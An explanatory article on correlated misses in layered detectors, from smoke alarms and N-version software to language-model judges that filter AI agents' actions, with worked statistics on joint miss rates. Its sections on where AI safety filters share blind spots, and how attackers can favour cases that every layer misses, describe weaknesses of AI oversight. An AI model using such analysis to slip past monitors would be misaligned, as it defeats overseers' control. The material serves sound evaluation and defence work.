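# Correlated misses in detection cascades and layered safety filters

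## What is a detection cascade, and why does it matter which cases its stages miss?

A detection cascade is a system that runs several detectors on the same stream of cases and combines their results into one decision. Airports screen luggage with a scanner and then human officers. Doctors follow a cheap test with a more expensive examination, face-detection software discards the empty parts of a picture in a series of quick checks, and companies that let AI systems act on their own put filters between a proposed action and its execution. Some designers add detectors to save money by running the expensive ones only where they are needed. Others want one detector to catch what another misses. How well that works depends on whether the detectors miss the same cases, which testing them one at a time does not show.

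### The terms

Each detector in such a system is called a stage, or often a layer in computer security and AI. A stage examines a case and either flags it or lets it pass. A miss (a "false negative" in statistics) is a case that the stage should have flagged but didn't, and a false alarm (a "false positive") is one that it flagged wrongly. The target may be a tumour, a face or a burglar. In the security examples, it is something harmful.

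The miss rate of a stage is the share of harmful cases that it lets through when judged alone, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of filters for the actions of AI agents, Yang (2026) counted misses on 560 actions that should be blocked and false alarms on 379 that should be allowed, and left 180 borderline actions out of both counts. Medical writers prefer to use sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 therefore misses 10% of sick people.

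The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every stage misses. A stage's conditional miss rate is its miss rate on the cases that another stage missed. Suppose one filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful messages, and a second filter misses 30 of those 100. The second filter's conditional miss rate is 30%, regardless of its miss rate on all 1,000 messages, and the pair's joint miss rate is 3%.

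### Three ways to combine stages

Under the AND rule, the system reports a case only if every stage flags it. Some burglar alarms work this way. A microwave motion sensor can react to people walking behind a thin wall, and an infrared sensor can react to a change in room temperature, so manufacturers put both in one unit and wire it to sound only when the two trip almost together. According to the Missoula Technology and Development Center's *Electronic Physical Security Toolbox*, the combined unit raises fewer false alarms than either sensor would alone, but its chance of detection is slightly lower. It is lower because the alarm stays silent if either sensor misses the burglar.

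Under the OR rule, the opposite arrangement, the system flags a case if any stage flags it, so only a joint miss lets a case through. Household smoke alarms are an example. Ionization alarms respond quickly to flaming fires, while photoelectric alarms respond sooner to smouldering ones. Staff at the CPSC, the US regulator of consumer products, recommend installing both kinds, and so does the USFA, the federal fire administration, because nobody can know in advance which kind of fire a house will have. Either alarm can wake the family if there is a fire, but either can also give a false alarm over burnt toast. In any OR system, adding a stage can only lower the number of misses and raise the number of false alarms.

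In a deferral cascade, a stage that uses few resources decides the cases it is sure of and sends the rest to a stage that uses more. The deferral rule determines which cases are sent on. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version for machine-learning classifiers, in which the system stops if the current classifier's confidence is high enough and otherwise calls the next one. Baggage screening is a familiar example. The explosives scanner clears some bags immediately. When a bag triggers an alarm, its image goes to trained officers in a separate room, according to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2008). The National Academies list the counts that the TSA can collect: bags cleared immediately by the machine, bags cleared by officers on screen, and bags cleared only in the inspection room.

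The three arrangements overlap. The baggage scanner can clear a bag but can't have it confiscated, so a bag is confiscated only if the scanner doesn't clear it and the officers all object to it. This gives the same results as the AND rule, but the officers don't have to look at every bag. If a first stage could flag cases outright but never clear them, the results would match the OR rule. A deferral cascade differs from both rules only if its first stage can clear some cases and flag others outright. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists the medical names for these schemes: "believe the positive" for OR, "believe the negative" for AND, and "believe the extreme" when only people with an indeterminate first result take the second test.

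### A thousand harmful items

If two filters, A and B, each miss 100 of the same 1,000 harmful items, the number of items that both miss can be anywhere from 0 to 100. It is 0 if they have no misses in common and 100 if they miss exactly the same items. If the misses are independent, meaning that B is as likely to miss an item A has missed as any other, B misses a tenth of A's 100, so both filters miss 10.

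| Misses of A and B | Items both filters miss | Harmful items lost under the OR rule | Harmful items lost under the AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Coincident | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disjoint | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Under the OR rule, which flags an item if either filter flags it, the pair misses only the items that both filters miss. Two mediocre filters therefore catch everything between them if they have no misses in common, but if they miss the same items, the second filter catches nothing new while taking resources to run and adding false alarms.

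Under the AND rule, an item is lost if it is on either list, because each filter can veto the other's detections. The number lost is 100 + 100 minus the overlap, since adding the two lists counts the shared items twice. More overlap therefore means fewer losses. The AND system never misses fewer items than a single filter, and it misses twice as many when the lists share no items.

Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms, reducing them in an OR system and increasing them in an AND system. Suppose each of two filters wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless items. The OR system, which flags an item when either filter does, raises 190 false alarms if the filters' errors are independent, 100 if they coincide and 200 if they are disjoint. The AND system, which requires both filters to flag an item, raises 10 if the errors are independent, 100 if they coincide and none if they are disjoint.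 The designer of an OR system therefore wants detectors that miss different harmful items but wrongly flag the same harmless ones, while the designer of an AND system wants the reverse.

These two overlaps are separate facts about a pair of detectors, and neither can be worked out from the other. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives each its own term in the formulas, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* must if infected and healthy animals are to be treated properly: one covariance for the infected and another for the healthy. (A covariance, here, is the amount by which the share of cases on which two tests agree in erring departs from what independence would give.)

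Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example of both effects. Patients in Oxford with bowel symptoms took the same stool test for hidden blood twice, and under the OR rule they counted as positive if either result was positive. The first round caught 9 of 10 cancers and correctly passed about 90% of the 1,299 people without cancer. If the two rounds were equally accurate and erred independently, together they should catch 99% of cancers and pass 81% of the people without cancer. But the second round missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair caught only 90% of cancers, and the pair passed 86% of the people without cancer. Both differences are in the direction that overlapping errors would produce. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate the size of the effect on misses. The false alarm figure is based on many more people, but part of the gap arose because the second round flagged fewer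 people without cancer than the first (111 against 129). At those rates, independent errors would give a pass rate of about 82% rather than 81%.

### The chain rule and the multiplication rule

The joint miss rate of two stages always obeys the chain rule of probability:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given A misses)

In the example, A misses 10% of the harmful items. If the misses are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, so the joint rate is 1%. If they coincide, B's conditional miss rate is 100% and the joint rate is 10%. If they are disjoint, both rates are zero. The rule holds whichever stage comes first, and it extends to longer stacks. With a third stage C, the joint rate is also multiplied by C's miss rate on the cases that A and B both missed.

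The multiplication rule looks almost the same:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

Multiplying the two miss rates uses B's overall miss rate in place of its miss rate on the cases A missed, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Independence is a strong claim, because it requires that B be no more or less likely to miss a case when A has missed it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the same point about medical tests. Under positive dependence, the second test is less sensitive among people the first test called negative, who are the people the second test was meant to help.

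People use the multiplication rule anyway, partly because the separate rates are often all they have. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says the rule is popular in medicine because it keeps the mathematics simple and because manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI safeguards, multiplying the miss rates of protective layers to compute what gets past all of them, but warns that the independence assumption fails in several known ways. Yang's measurements show that the rule can be nearly right for one pair of detectors and badly wrong for another. A set of hand-written patterns and a language model acting as judge both missed 1.3% of harmful actions, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicted. Two language-model judges both missed 5.2%, compared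 with a prediction of 1.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought the problem to security from software reliability, where engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini call such claims "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct", and report experiments in which the versions' failures were strongly correlated. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single versions. They write the joint miss rate of two intrusion detectors as the product of the separate rates plus a covariance. In the example of the two filters, the product is 1%. The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, 9 percentage points if they coincide, and −1 point if they never overlap.

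Littlewood and Strigini point out that the best pair of detectors would never miss the same case. This requires negative dependence, with each detector strong where the other is weak. They think this is hard to achieve in full, but it is a better target than independence, which engineers often treat as the ideal.

### What the separate rates do settle

Separate miss rates cannot give the joint rate, but they do fence it in. Write a and b for the miss rates of A and B. Then

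max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are known in mathematics as the Fréchet inequalities. The upper limit is the length of the shorter list, since the overlap can't be longer than that. The lower limit is above zero only for poor detectors, whose miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one filter misses 600 of 1,000 items and another misses 700, the two lists have 1,300 entries between them, so at least 300 items must be on both. For two filters that each miss 10%, the limits are 0 and 10%, which are the disjoint and coincident rows of the table.

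The separate rates don't narrow the range any further. The multiplication rule's prediction is very near the favourable end of that range, and it gets nearer as the detectors improve. At miss rates of 10%, the true joint rate can be ten times the product. At 1% it can be a hundred times the product, and for the software versions that fail once in a thousand demands, a thousand times. Adding stages widens the gap. By multiplication, three filters that each miss 10% should jointly miss 0.1%, and ten should miss one item in ten billion, but the upper limit stays at 10% because all the filters could miss the same items. Another stage lowers that limit only if its own miss rate is below that of every existing stage.

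The AND rule is much less sensitive to correlation between misses. Its loss lies between the larger of the two miss rates and their sum. For the two filters, that is between 100 and 200 items, so the estimate of 190 from assuming independence is at most 10 too low. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (Athey, Sawmya and Shavit, 2025) analyses a system of this type, in which one detector scans a coarse version of a microscope image and a second checks only the regions the first flagged. In one illustration, the coarse detector finds 80% of the objects and the fine one 85%. Multiplying gives 68% for the pair, but by the same bounds the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 80%. Athey and colleagues name the independence assumption as the main limitation of their theory, but it is fairly mild for planning purposes, because most of the possible error lies in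 underestimating how many objects the pair finds. In an OR system, the same assumption can underestimate the misses by orders of magnitude.

### Confident errors in a deferral cascade

In a deferral cascade a harmful case can escape at two points. The first stage may clear it, or the first stage may defer it and the second stage miss it. These are different cases, so the misses simply add up:

total misses = harmful cases the first stage clears + deferred harmful cases the second stage misses

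Suppose that of 1,000 harmful items, the first stage flags 700, wrongly clears 40 and defers 260 to the second stage. If the second stage misses a tenth of what it receives, it misses 26, and the cascade misses 66 in total. Even with a perfect second stage, the cascade would still miss the 40 that the first stage confidently cleared, because the second stage never receives them. In an OR system, where both stages see every item, the second stage might have caught all 40. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same observation about testing patients. If the first test has poor sensitivity, the sequence performs poorly even when the second test is excellent, because patients with a false negative on the first test are never given the second.

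The figure of a tenth may also be too low. The second stage receives only the items that the first stage could not settle, and its miss rate on these may differ from its miss rate on the whole stream. If it would miss 100 of the full 1,000 but misses 78 of the 260 deferred items, the cascade misses 118 in total, 18 more than if the second stage ran alone on every item.

The sum extends to any number of stages. *Guided-Processing Outperforms Duty-Cycling for Energy-Efficient Systems* (Le and Jones, 2017) studies sensor networks in which low-energy early stages can only clear a signal or pass it on, and only the last stage can declare a detection. The total risk of a miss is then one term for wrongful clearing at each early stage plus one for the last stage, while false alarms can arise only at the last stage. Le and Jones accept this asymmetry because targets are rare, so an early stage that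 could declare detections would mostly declare false ones. However, each added early stage may wrongly clear a target, and later stages cannot recover it.

A designer can reduce the first stage's confident errors by making it defer more cases, but a stage that defers everything saves nothing. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) defines a deferral rule as safe if the probability that the first stage keeps a case and gets it wrong stays within a chosen cap. The paper adds that such a rule may not exist for a given first stage, because the model's confidence score may not distinguish the cases it gets wrong from those it gets right. This definition counts errors over all cases, but a detector of rare harms needs a cap that applies to the harmful cases alone. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a first stage that confidently cleared every harmful case and made no other mistakes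 would be wrong on 0.1% of all cases, so it would satisfy a cap of 0.1% without catching any harm.

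## Why do separately built detectors miss the same cases?

Engineers who used N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s, hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. A version that gives a wrong output corresponds to a detector that misses a case.

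### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 versions of a program, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All 27 students worked from the same specification, and earlier use had removed ambiguities from it. They were told not to discuss the project and could ask questions only by email.

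Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, judging by the paper's test statistic. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

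Some pairs were far worse than that average. One Virginia version failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them too. The Irvine version failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. If they were detectors, the Irvine version's miss rate would be below 0.1%, but its conditional miss rate, given a miss by the Virginia version, would be 100%. Another Irvine version failed on 260 inputs and shared none of those failures with any Virginia version.

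About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that such mistakes happen because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and they do not blame the specification. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

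### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

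In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, which depends on whether the versions fail on the same inputs. The UCLA study had not reported that. In their own experiment, four of the 27 versions made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Other faults looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs, but caused failures on the same inputs.

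They also doubted that the UCLA versions had much room to differ. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, while their own was short because they had deliberately left the choice of algorithm to the students. Finally, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

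Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. Their programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and they acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. The result also did not show that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that, in Knight and Leveson's experiment, systems of three versions taking a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were less reliable than some single versions.

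Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately built versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low, as they are for the most critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again now that language models have made them easy to write.

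### How difficulty alone makes versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programmers who never communicate should be expected to write versions that fail on the same inputs. Their model starts from the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Each version is a random draw from this population, and two versions developed independently are two separate draws. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of the population that fails on x, which later writers call the difficulty of x.

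On any given input, the two versions really are independent. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is an average over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

Here X is the next input, E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. The first term on the right is what the multiplication rule gives. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Independently developed detectors therefore fail independently only in that unlikely case.

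Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The coins don't influence each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition applies, which raises the chance of a tail on the other.

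The effect is much larger when most inputs are trivial and a few are hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a hypothetical program with five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying their individual failure rates would give 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low. Once one version has failed, the input is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the chance that the other version fails too is 64%.

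Even mildly difficult inputs can make redundancy less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no input causes more than 10% of possible programs to fail, and about 99% of inputs cause none to fail. To bring its failure probability below one in a billion, a majority-vote system would need 5 versions if they failed independently, but 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The result shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failure. It concerns the average over all pairs that the process might produce, so a particular pair may do better, and two versions could by luck fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer also can't use the model to predict the joint failure rate of a new system, because estimating θ(x) would take many independently written programs.

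Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument from software to hardware whose chance of failure varies with the operating environment. A detector's miss rate also varies with the case. A faint tumour, for example, is harder for any reader to see than a large one.

### Two detectors with different difficulties

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is just as hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) removes this restriction. In its model, the two teams can use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, and each method has its own difficulty function. An input that often causes failures in programs written with one method may rarely do so in programs written with the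 other. If the hard inputs differ enough, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini carried this model over to a pair of intrusion detectors, A and B. Let x be a specific attack, described in enough detail to include conditions that affect both detectors, such as the amount of network traffic at the time. P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x. θ_A(x) is the probability that A misses x, and θ_B(x) is the same for B. The overall miss rates are the averages of these probabilities over all attacks:

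Q_A = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) and Q_B = Σ P(x) θ_B(x)

Now assume that for any given attack the two detectors miss independently. They both miss x with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x), so for the next, unknown attack

P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the two difficulty functions,

cov(θ_A, θ_B) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) − Q_A Q_B

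Moving Q_A Q_B to the other side gives Littlewood and Strigini's equation:

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. If A and B had the same difficulty function, the covariance would become Eckhardt and Lee's variance. Many detectors always give the same output for the same input. For these, θ is either 0 or 1 for every attack, so the assumption that A and B miss a given attack independently holds automatically.

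### The same miss rates with very different overlaps

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and that the same attacks are hard for both detectors. Each detector misses 2% of the easy attacks and 82% of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. Both detectors miss the same attack 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of the time. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%. The difference of 5.8 percentage points is the covariance between their misses.

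Now suppose that each detector has its own hard class. One tenth of attacks are hard only for A, another tenth are hard only for B, and the remaining 80% are easy for both. Each detector still misses 2% of the attacks that are easy for it and 82% of those that are hard, so each still misses 10% overall. But an attack that is hard for A is easy for B, so the probability that both miss it is only 0.82 × 0.02, or about 1.6%. The joint miss rate falls to about 0.4%, and the covariance is −0.6 points.

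| Attacks, out of 1,000 | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same hard class** | | | | |
| Easy for both | 900 | 18 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Hard for both | 100 | 82 | 82 | 67.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 67.6 |
| **Different hard classes** | | | | |
| Easy for both | 800 | 16 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Hard for A only | 100 | 82 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Hard for B only | 100 | 2 | 82 | 1.6 |
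| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.6 |

A tester who reports one average for each detector gets 10% and 10% in both examples, although the first pair lets through almost nineteen times as many attacks as the second. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want detectors tested by type of attack. Nobody can know θ_A(x) for every conceivable attack, but a miss rate for each type is something a tester can estimate. If C_i is the i-th type, and Q_A|i and Q_B|i are the two miss rates on attacks of that type, the equation becomes

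P(both miss) = Σ P(C_i) × [Q_A|i × Q_B|i + cov_i(θ_A, θ_B)]

where cov_i is the covariance within the type. This last term vanishes if at least one of the detectors is equally likely to miss every attack of the type. In the two examples both detectors are, so multiplying within each row of the table and adding up gives the right answer. With real attacks, a type may still contain easier and harder cases. The tester can then split it further, for instance into attacks under heavy and light network load, until little variation is left.

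Even without any assumption about the covariance, testing by type can narrow the possible range, because the upper Fréchet limit applies within each type:

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(C_i) × min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i)

For the pair with different hard classes, this lowers the upper limit to 2%, from the 10% given by the overall miss rates alone. For the pair with the same hard class, the limit stays at 10% because neither detector is better than the other on any type.

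### Shared causes other than difficulty

In the models so far, the two detectors share only the cases they see. Real detectors often share more, such as training data, preprocessing, an underlying model or a specification. Any of these can cause joint misses that the difficulty of the cases does not explain.

Suppose a detector misses a particular attack only when its training data contains no similar example, and one data set in ten contains none. Two detectors trained on separately collected data both miss the attack one time in a hundred, while two trained on the same data both miss it one time in ten. The attack is equally difficult for both pairs, but the second pair's misses on it are no longer independent. The joint miss rate therefore includes the covariance between the two detectors' misses on each attack, averaged over all attacks, in addition to the covariance between their difficulty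 functions.

Shared preprocessing can directly cause detectors to miss the same cases. If one program shrinks every photograph before two classifiers examine it, neither can use a detail that the shrinking destroyed. Two judges built by giving different instructions to one language model may also misinterpret the same input because they share that model.

A blind spot in the specification is the hardest of these to notice, because the people who write the tests usually work from the same document. If a content policy leaves out some kind of harm, every filter built to the policy may let it through, and the test set may count that as correct. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had a similar limit, since it would not have detected a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference program. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their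 conclusion.

A high joint miss rate is not enough to tell which of these causes produced it. The two language-model judges in Yang's study might have missed the same cases because those cases were hard, because both judges had learned the same mistakes in training, or for both reasons. Researchers have begun to estimate how much of the overlap in AI filters' misses comes from difficulty. This matters because the causes have different remedies. New training data or a different base model can remove mistakes that detectors share through training, but if some cases are hard for every detector of a certain kind, they will be hard for another detector of that kind too.

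### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways in which designers try to keep redundant parts from failing together.

Separation means isolating the parts from as many common influences as possible. Two servers may have separate power supplies, and two teams of programmers may have no contact. Knight and Leveson's students were well separated, some by 3,000 miles. At best, separation would make the parts fail independently, but in practice it can't achieve even that, because the parts still receive the same inputs and some inputs are harder than others.

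Forced diversity means making the parts differ so that the remaining common influences should affect them differently. For example, a manager might require two teams to use different algorithms, hoping they will find different parts of the problem hard. Airbus used forced diversity in the A320's flight control software. Under Littlewood and Miller's model, there are at least some situations where forced diversity can only reduce the correlation, all else being equal. In theory, it can make the correlation negative or eliminate joint failures. How much it achieves in practice is hard to predict, and it has drawbacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps protect against mistakes in the requirements.

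Tailored diversity also uses knowledge of where each part is weak. If one component is unreliable in the heat, the designer pairs it with one that works best in the heat, even if that one is unreliable in the cold. In a layered defence, each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The ideal is again a joint miss rate of zero, though each layer is likely to miss some threats.

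Intrusion detection seems a promising place for tailoring because signature-based detectors look for the marks of known attacks, while anomaly-based detectors look for unusual activity. Littlewood and Strigini note that advertisements treat the benefit of combining the two as self-evident. They think a designer may be able to judge from the cues each detector uses which pairs have low covariance, but they would still want miss rates by attack type. Other researchers have since measured the overlap among security products directly.

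Diversity that protects a system against one threat may not protect it against another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. Spreading the servers around the world protects them well against fires and floods, but not against a software defect they all share. Running different software on them would help with the defect, but not with traffic heavy enough to disable every server.

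### Are deliberate attacks random events?

Some security specialists object to this way of reasoning. Attackers choose what to do, so it seems wrong to assign a probability to an attack as if it were a random event. A related complaint is that an attacker who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a second copy of it.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that software engineers once raised the same objection to measuring the reliability of programs. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, so its failures seemed "systematic" rather than random. But nobody knows when such an input will arrive, so the program's user sees failures at unpredictable times. Similarly, a breach may be deliberate, but the defender doesn't know who will attack next, when, or how. A probability can express the strength of the defender's beliefs about this, even for an event that will happen only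 once.

They accept that intent makes some difference. Once attackers have found a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so figures for new kinds of attack don't apply after the discovery. Estimates are also much better for some threats than for others. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but past cases are almost no help in estimating the risk of a single attack by a hostile government. They also agree that a second copy of a defence may add little, which is why they want the defences to differ.

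The reply justifies using probabilities, but attackers can change them, because P(x) in the equation describes the attacks that actually arrive. If hard attacks rose from 10% to half of the total in the first example, each detector would miss 42% of attacks and 34% would get past both, although neither detector had changed. The pair with different hard classes would do much better, since only 1.6% of attacks would get past both detectors even if every attack came from A's hard class. This protection lasts as long as no attack is hard for both.

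## How is the overlap of misses measured on labelled cases?

A tester who knows which cases are harmful and has run every stage on all of them can measure overlap by counting. With two stages, A and B, each harmful case is missed by both, missed only by A, missed only by B, or caught by both. A deferral cascade in normal use does not supply these counts, because its later stages never see the cases that the first stage cleared.

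The 560 harmful actions in Yang's study give two such tables. One compares two language-model judges, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. The other compares a layer of hand-written rules with the Opus judge. In both tables, a verdict that sends the action to a human counts as a catch.

| | Opus judge misses | Opus judge catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku judge misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
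| Haiku judge catches | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

| | Opus judge misses | Opus judge catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules miss | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Rules catch | 52 | 433 | 485 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

The Opus judge misses 59 actions. The Haiku judge catches 30 of them and the rules catch 52, even though the rules miss more actions on their own than the Haiku judge does.

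Once the totals are known, each table has only one free number. If the two judges had missed 20 actions together instead of 29, the other cells would have to be 39, 39 and 462. Every statistic for a pair therefore compares the joint count with the totals. Different statistics can still rank pairs differently, so it matters which one a tester reports.

### Conditional miss rates and the ratio to the prediction

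The Opus judge misses 10.5% of all the actions, but 49% (29 of 59) of those that the Haiku judge missed. It misses 9.3% of the 75 actions that the rules missed, slightly below its overall rate. The rules miss 13.4% of all the actions and 11.9% of those that the Opus judge missed.

The multiplication rule predicts 59 × 59 / 560 = 6.2 joint misses for the two judges, but they had 29, which is 4.7 times as many. For the rules and the judge, it predicts 7.9, and they had 7, which is 0.89 times as many. The ratio of actual to predicted joint misses equals the conditional miss rate divided by the overall miss rate (49% / 10.5% = 4.7 for the two judges), so the two figures give the same information.

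The Fréchet inequalities cap the ratio at 9.5 for judges that each miss 10.5%, and at 100 for judges that each miss 1%. A ratio of 5 would mean that the weaker judges share about half their misses but the stronger ones share only 5%.

A second stage can still help when the ratio is high. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the gain from a second layer as the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer catches. The gain is positive whenever the second layer catches anything the first missed. For example, adding the Haiku judge to the Opus judge roughly halves the miss rate, from 10.5% to 5.2%.

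### The correlation φ

The most common single figure is φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of zeros and ones, with a one for each miss. From the four cells it is

φ = (both × neither − A only × B only) / √(A's misses × A's catches × B's misses × B's catches)

where "neither" is the number of cases that neither stage missed. For the two judges this is (29 × 471 − 30 × 30) / (59 × 501) = 0.43. For the rules and the judge it is −0.02.

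A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a miss indicator with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Littlewood and Strigini's equation for the joint miss rate can therefore be written with φ in place of the covariance:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two judges, the product p₁p₂ is 1.1% and the second term is 0.43 × 9.4%, or 4.1%, and they add up to the observed 5.2%. The identity holds for any two stages that judge the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that some safeguards change the text before passing it on, for example by adding a prefix to the prompt. The next stage then judges a different input, so a φ measured by running both stages on the same inputs may no longer apply.

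φ can reach 1 only if the two stages miss exactly the same cases, which requires equal miss rates. If one stage misses more, some of its misses must be unshared. With p₁ as the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

This ceiling is 0.87 for the rules and the judge, but it can be far lower. Another judge in Yang's study, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, missed 8 of the 560 actions, and the Haiku judge missed 6 of those 8. Their φ is 0.25, and it could not have exceeded 0.35 even if the Haiku judge had missed all 8. Haiku and Opus have a higher φ of 0.43, but their miss rates are equal, so their ceiling is 1. Dividing each φ by its ceiling gives 0.72 for GPT-5.5 and Haiku and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

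Yang divides by φ_max to compare pairs with different miss rates. Negative correlations are instead bounded by the lower limit of φ, which is much closer to zero when misses are rare. Even if the rules and the judge shared no misses, their φ would be only −0.13. A small negative φ can therefore reflect a considerable tendency to miss different cases.

### Odds ratios, agreement and double faults

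The odds ratio compares the odds that one detector misses a case when another has missed it with the odds when the other has caught it. When the Haiku judge has missed an action, the odds that the Opus judge misses it too are 29 to 30. When the Haiku judge has caught it, they are 30 to 471, so the odds ratio is 15.2. For the rules and the judge the ratio is 0.86, where 1 would mean independence. Unequal miss rates do not limit how high the odds ratio can go. It is 28 for the GPT-5.5 and Haiku judges, which makes them the more strongly associated pair, as they are by the normalised φ. The odds ratio is unstable when either of the "one only" cells is small. If such a cell holds two or three cases, one more or fewer changes the ratio greatly, and if it holds none, the ratio becomes infinite.

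Yule's Q converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1:

Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1)

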